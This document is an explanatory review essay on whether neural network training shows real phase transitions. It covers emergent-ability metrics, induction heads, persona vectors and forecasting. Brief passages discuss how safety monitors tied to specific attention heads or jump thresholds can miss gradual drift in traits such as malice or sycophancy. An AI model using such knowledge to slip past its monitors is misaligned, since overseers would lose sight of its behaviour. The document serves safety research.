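In a forum discussion of SLT and AI safety, a reader asked whether anyone had established that phase transitions occur in the training of networks larger than toy models. The reader knew of many S-shaped loss curves, but none clearly caused by a change in the minimum of some energy. Murfet replied that the answer depends on the kind of transition. Dynamical transitions, in which first one critical point and then another shapes the path of gradient descent, are easy to observe, but researchers have no agreed definition of them, and larger networks may lack clear plateaus. Bayesian transitions outside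 toy networks were "not established yet", though Murfet was reasonably confident that they exist.

The reader also wished people would say whether they mean an S-shaped curve or something more precise by "phase transition". The looser usage persists. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) deliberately use the term for any qualitative shift in a model's behaviour or internals.

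### Sharp curves from smooth improvement

Suppose that a task takes ten steps and that a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. It completes the whole task with probability p^10:

| p | Success on the whole task | Average number of wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.70 | 3% | 3 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

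As the probability p of getting each step right rises from 0.70 to 0.95, the success rate on the whole task rises from 0.03 to 0.60. An evaluator who records only whole successes sees an ability appear, even though the number of wrong steps falls steadily.

The same curve appears in the Ising chain. If p is the probability that two neighbouring spins agree, then p^10 is the probability that all the spins in a chain of eleven agree. The chain has no phase transition at any finite coupling, however steeply this probability rises.

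Longer tasks don't make the change more abrupt either, if one plots success against the logarithm of the loss. The loss per step, −ln p, has to fall by a factor of about 22 for the success rate to rise from 10% to 90%, whether the task has ten steps or a thousand. The success rate on a longer task just starts to rise at a lower loss.

This bears on a dispute about emergent abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) defined these as abilities absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, and noted that performance often stays near chance up to some threshold of scale. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the jumps in performance come mainly from the choice of metric. They assumed that loss per token falls as a power law in the number of parameters. Under that assumption, if a test counts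 an answer only when all its tokens are right, accuracy follows the same kind of curve as the ten-step task.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Accuracy on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers seemed to jump with model size. When they scored the same answers by the number of tokens that would need correcting, performance improved smoothly. They also found that small models had been doing better than chance, but the original tests had too few questions to show it. At p = 0.5 in the table, for example, a model would most likely get none of 100 questions right.

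Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that others had identified there appeared under two metrics. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the right option has the highest probability. Schaeffer and colleagues also made a small image network appear to gain an ability suddenly by scoring it strictly enough.

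*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects to their smooth metric, which counts wrong digits. If a model gives 2724 as the sum of 4237 and 5487, only one digit is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. This is a fair criticism of that metric, but it doesn't affect the general argument, because one can also score a model by the probability it assigns to the correct answer.

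A jump that depends on the metric can still matter in practice. If a cyberattack needs ten steps, completing only nine may do no damage. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, the risk therefore rises as p^10. An evaluator can forecast this kind of jump by measuring the steps separately, but forecasting is harder when the underlying ability itself changes abruptly.

### Sharp changes in continuous metrics

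The choice of metric doesn't explain every sudden improvement. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them throughout training. On eight of twelve datasets, performance improved from the start as the pretraining loss fell. On the other four, which consisted of exam questions and mathematical word problems, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. For the two sets of exam questions, they also measured the probability the models assigned to the right answer, and the threshold remained.

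This is good evidence that the threshold isn't only an artefact of counting right answers, but it is weak evidence for a phase transition, because performance climbs gradually once the loss is below 2.2. If the number of parameters corresponds to system size, the change should also get sharper in larger models, but models of all three sizes lie on the same curve when Du and colleagues plot performance against loss.

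*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares training runs that differ only in their random seeds. When small addition models were tested on longer numbers, the runs fell into two groups instead of spreading around an average, even under a continuous metric, the highest loss on any token of the answer. An average over such runs can change smoothly with model size even though each run either succeeds or fails. Two groups would also be expected near a first-order transition, where two states compete. To show that such a transition occurs, researchers would have to check that runs between the two groups become rarer as the system grows.

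Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric explains some but not all reported jumps. Which changes in behaviour reflect real changes in a model's internal mechanisms is, in their view, still an open question.

### How induction heads form

The formation of induction heads is the best-studied example of an abrupt change inside language models. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated sequences. If a text contains "A B C" and later "A B", the head predicts C. The induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer, which records at each position what the previous token was. It uses these records to find the earlier position where B was the previous token, and copies the token there, which is C.

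Olsson and co-authors found in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that induction heads form within a narrow window of training. Barez and colleagues report that the window in those models ran from roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. During the same window, the models became much better at using earlier text, which Olsson and co-authors measured by comparing the loss at the 500th token of a passage with the loss at the 50th. The ordinary loss curve shows only a small bump. Even a small bump is remarkable, because the curve averages over thousands of tokens, and learning arithmetic, for example, would hardly register on it. Models with only one layer, which can't form the two-step circuit, have no bump.

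Olsson and co-authors also built the circuit's first step, recording the previous token, into the architecture. One-layer models then learned to use earlier text, and deeper models learned to do so sooner. This is strong evidence that the circuit causes the improvement, but it doesn't show that a free energy has two competing minima.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied abrupt learning in a two-layer transformer. Each input showed two images of handwritten characters with randomly assigned labels, then repeated one of the characters, and the network had to give its label. The network first learned to choose between the two labels at random and stayed at 50% accuracy. Then its loss dropped suddenly and its accuracy rose to 99.99%.

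In a network trained by Singh and colleagues, all eight second-layer heads came to behave somewhat like induction heads. The strongest could solve the task alone with 98% accuracy, and so could the other seven together. Barez and colleagues describe this as many heads improving gradually and adding up to a sharp overall change. But Singh and colleagues also trained networks with only one active second-layer head, and their loss still dropped suddenly, though usually later. The combined improvement of many heads therefore can't be the main cause of the sharpness.

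Singh and colleagues looked for the cause within a single head. They divided its circuit into three parts: recording the previous token, matching, and copying the label to the output. They then trained the network again with some parts already working from the start:

| Working from the start | Left to learn | How the loss fell |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All three parts | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 steps |
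| Recording | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 steps |
| Copying | Recording and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 steps |
| Recording and copying | Matching | Nearly smooth |
| Recording and matching | Copying | Smooth |

The sharp drop appears only when the network has to learn several parts together. Each part helps little until the others work, so the gradient for every part is tiny at first. Adam Jermyn and Buck Shlegeris had described this mechanism in 2022, and the forum reader suspected that it explained induction heads.

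In a small example, three numbers a, b and c start at 0.1, and gradient descent lowers the loss ½(1 − abc)². The number a changes at the rate bc(1 − abc), which is about 0.01 at first. The product abc stays below 10% of its target of 1 for about 8 units of time, then rises from 10% to 90% in only 2. If b and c are instead fixed at 1, a reaches 90% in 2.2 units with no plateau. The plateau comes from the same kind of saddle that produces steps in deep linear networks.

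The analysis also explains why the drop came later when Singh and colleagues used more kinds of character or more labels. The network took longer to learn matching when there were more kinds of character, and longer to learn copying when there were more labels.

When induction heads form in a language model depends on the training setup as well as the data. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that batch size, context length and how often pairs of tokens repeat all affect the timing. The heads form after fewer tokens when batches are smaller or contexts are shorter. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) also found that longer contexts slow their emergence. The effect of batch size matters for SLT because a Bayesian transition depends on the number of examples, not on how they are grouped into batches. The posterior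 alone therefore can't determine when induction heads form.

Important changes can also continue after the ability has appeared. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) tracked every attention head in three models through pretraining. Pythia 1B could continue repeated sequences after about 6 billion tokens and OLMo 1B after about 10 billion, but different heads took over this task during the rest of training. In the third model, OLMoE, the two strongest heads at first gave the right token about 160 times as much attention as it would get if attention were uniform. By the end of training, one head gave it 3 times the uniform amount and the other gave it just the uniform amount. A safety monitor attached to those heads would have stopped working, although the model still had the ability.

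### Character and knowledge

Runjin Chen and co-authors introduced persona vectors in 2025 to track character traits such as malice and sycophancy. A persona vector is the difference between a model's average internal activity when it expresses a trait and when it expresses the opposite. During fine-tuning, changes in a model's character correlate strongly with movement along the corresponding vector. Even without a phase transition, researchers can use the vector to monitor a trait during training and to check training data in advance for examples that would push the model along it.

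Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, searched 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B for the origin of persona vectors and could extract usable ones after 0.22% of pretraining. The vector for "evil" reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while the one for humour barely worked by the end, so there was no single moment at which the model acquired personas. The vectors also kept changing direction. The earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, and the similarity rose steadily over later checkpoints. Vectors from early checkpoints could still steer the finished chat model.

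The method itself produces part of the threshold that may make the early onset look like a transition. It requires coherent text that clearly expresses the trait, so it can't detect a persona in a model that doesn't yet write well. Moskvoretskii and colleagues acknowledge that the representations may exist earlier.

How far fine-tuning shifts a model's character depends on the method. *Objective Matters* (2026) measured this shift from models' answers to questions about narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy, rather than from their internal activity. After Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned on harmless mathematical problems, most shifts at small and medium training budgets were indistinguishable from chance. Two methods, one of which penalises departures from the original model, produced almost no drift at any budget.

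A test for sudden jumps can miss a large change that happens gradually. Suppose a developer scores a trait from 0 to 100 at every checkpoint and investigates any change of more than two points from the previous checkpoint. A drift of one point per checkpoint would move the score by 40 points in 40 checkpoints without prompting an investigation. Comparing each checkpoint with the original model, using the same threshold, would detect the drift at the third checkpoint.

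Models also accumulate factual and common-sense knowledge slowly, although they learn linguistic knowledge early and quickly, according to a review by Barez and colleagues. A model might learn any one fact abruptly, as the theory of many small skills predicts, but dangerous expertise consists of many facts. Controlling the data may therefore be more useful than watching for a transition. Kyle O'Brien and co-authors removed text related to biological hazards from the pretraining data of 6.9-billion-parameter models, and the models didn't acquire the targeted knowledge.

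Memorisation of private information is similar. Jaydeep Borkar and co-authors found that adding one person's details to the training data made a model memorise about 7.5 times as much of other people's details. Although a model's ability to repeat any one passage is nearly all-or-nothing, the total amount it can repeat grows passage by passage.

### Has anyone tested for sharpening in language models?

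Finite-size scaling could settle many of these cases, and it has worked on simpler systems. *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (2026) studies the critical step size of gradient descent in a theoretical model of training. The curves for different system sizes cross at one step size and fall on a single curve after rescaling, as expected at a phase transition. *Transition of AI Models in dependence of noise* (2025) examines how added noise destroys a model's accuracy, and describes a transition that narrows as the number of units grows. Neither result concerns the moment when a language model acquires an ability.

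For language models, it is hard to choose what to treat as the system size. In their grokking experiments, Bi and colleagues enlarged the addition table instead of the network. They argue that changing the width, depth or number of parameters amounts to switching between different classes of model. They also stated in advance what would count as evidence against a transition, such as curves that failed to sharpen or a crossing point that drifted with size. Few claims of transitions in language models come with such conditions.

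*Latent Object Permanence* (2026) proposes a finite-size scaling law for language models as a hypothesis. It considers already-trained models from different developers, ranging from 1.5 to 30 billion parameters. Training data and architecture therefore vary along with size, which makes any sharpening of a transition in larger models hard to interpret.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* tracks a model with 3.6 million parameters during training. Several statistics of the text the model generates, including word length and the number of distinct words, change at about the same time. The paper takes this timing as evidence of a phase transition. But all the statistics come from the same text, so any large improvement in the writing would probably change them together. The experiment also used only one model size, so it can't show whether the change becomes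 sharper in larger models.

The closest attempt is by Wang and Du (2026), in *Finite-Size Gradient Transport in Large Language Model Pretraining*. They compared four sizes of one family of language models and five of another, up to 410 million parameters, at many points in training. At each point they took the gradient, or for the second family the change in the weights between checkpoints, and ran a simulated avalanche:

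1. Assign each parameter to a node in a random network, with its gradient as a load.
2. Mark as active every load above a threshold, set so that a tenth of the nodes start out active.
3. Move 30% of each active load to the neighbouring nodes.
4. Repeat until no load exceeds the threshold, and count how often nodes were active.

The count grows roughly as N^D, where N is the number of parameters. In earlier experiments on grokking, D crossed 1 near the time the network generalised. In both families of language models, D stayed close to 1 for most of training, with no sharp crossing. A value of 1 means only that the avalanche grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

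Wang and Du don't claim that language models are at a critical point, and they stress that D ≈ 1 wouldn't show that they are. Their result also doesn't rule out transitions in particular abilities, because the avalanche combines all the parameters and its random network isn't based on the model's own connections. Measuring how a property depends on size is a useful start, but they didn't measure whether a change during training gets sharper as size increases.

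Nobody appears to have run the full test on a language model during training. Induction heads would be a good candidate because researchers can measure their strength directly. Researchers would need to train one architecture at several sizes on the same data, with many random seeds and frequent checkpoints, and compare how long the heads take to form.

A change could become sharper relative to the whole run as networks get larger, without any competition between phases. Larger networks usually start with smaller individual weights, which lengthen plateaus in the loss without slowing the drops, as in deep linear networks. Sharpening would count against a crossover, but it would support a thermodynamic explanation only if it also occurred at the rate that theory predicts.

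### Recognising transitions afterwards and predicting them

A theory of transitions would be most useful for safety if it gave warning of them. Barez and colleagues find that the evidence on the local learning coefficient (LLC) is "largely retrospective". Researchers detect changes in the LLC after training and match them to events they already know about. No one has yet used it to predict a transition. The same is true of nearly all progress measures, including those for modular addition.

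Matching events to stage boundaries afterwards can make a method look better than it is. Suppose a method divides a run into stages with five boundaries, and an event counts as a match if it falls within 5% of the run's length on either side of a boundary. The matching windows could then cover half the run, so an unrelated event would have up to a 50% chance of matching.

SLT has made one advance prediction of a more general kind. In 2023, before the work on stages in small transformers, Murfet used the free energy formula to predict stages in which the loss stays roughly constant while the LLC falls. Hoogland and colleagues then found one such stage in their language model and two in their regression model. This is a success for the theory, but the prediction covered only the type of event, not when it would happen or what the network would learn.

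A critic in the same discussion replied that almost any test for large changes would have revealed these stages, and that researchers can check a model's abilities directly during training. Murfet answered that some of the stages are barely visible in the loss, and that without the LLC nobody would know which of thousands of possible measurements to check. The critic would be persuaded if SLT improved predictions of how models behave, so a forecast made before a training run would address the disagreement better than finding more matches afterwards.

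Methods that don't use phase-transition physics have come closer to predicting when new abilities will appear. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell and co-authors fine-tuned small models on a task they couldn't yet do. Fine-tuning makes the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. By measuring how this shift depends on the amount of fine-tuning data, they could predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computing power would have the ability without fine-tuning.

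Erik Jones and co-authors used the most dangerous queries in a small sample to forecast rare harmful answers across about a thousand times as many queries. Other researchers use persona vectors and similar internal signals to predict whether a fine-tuned model will become misaligned. Barez and colleagues still think prospective forecasting is underdeveloped for the changes that matter most to safety.

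### Transitions as reference points

The roadmap team accepted that much interesting physics happens far from phase transitions, but replied that transitions can still be useful "tethers" in the space of theories, fixed places from which to understand the smooth regions between them.

In the square-lattice Ising model, a result derived at the phase transition also describes much of the smooth region around it. In the disordered phase, correlations between spins fade over a characteristic distance, the correlation length. Close to the transition, the inverse of this length is approximately 4(0.4407 − J), where J is the coupling between spins. This formula is within 3% of the exact value at J = 0.40 and within about 21% at J = 0.20, which is less than half the critical coupling.

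This works because physicists can vary the coupling on both sides of the transition, they know how far a given magnet is from it, and most of the magnet's other details are irrelevant in the renormalization-group sense. A theory of network training would need to meet the same three conditions. Edge-of-chaos theory already meets them for untrained networks, where the distance of χ from 1 determines how deep a trainable network can be, even well away from the critical point.

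The best-understood training transitions are in toy models, and nobody has shown that they determine what happens between the abrupt changes in a language model. To apply the idea to a drifting character trait, researchers would have to find a transition that the trait is drifting towards or away from, then show that the distance to it predicts the model's behaviour better than the persona vector alone.
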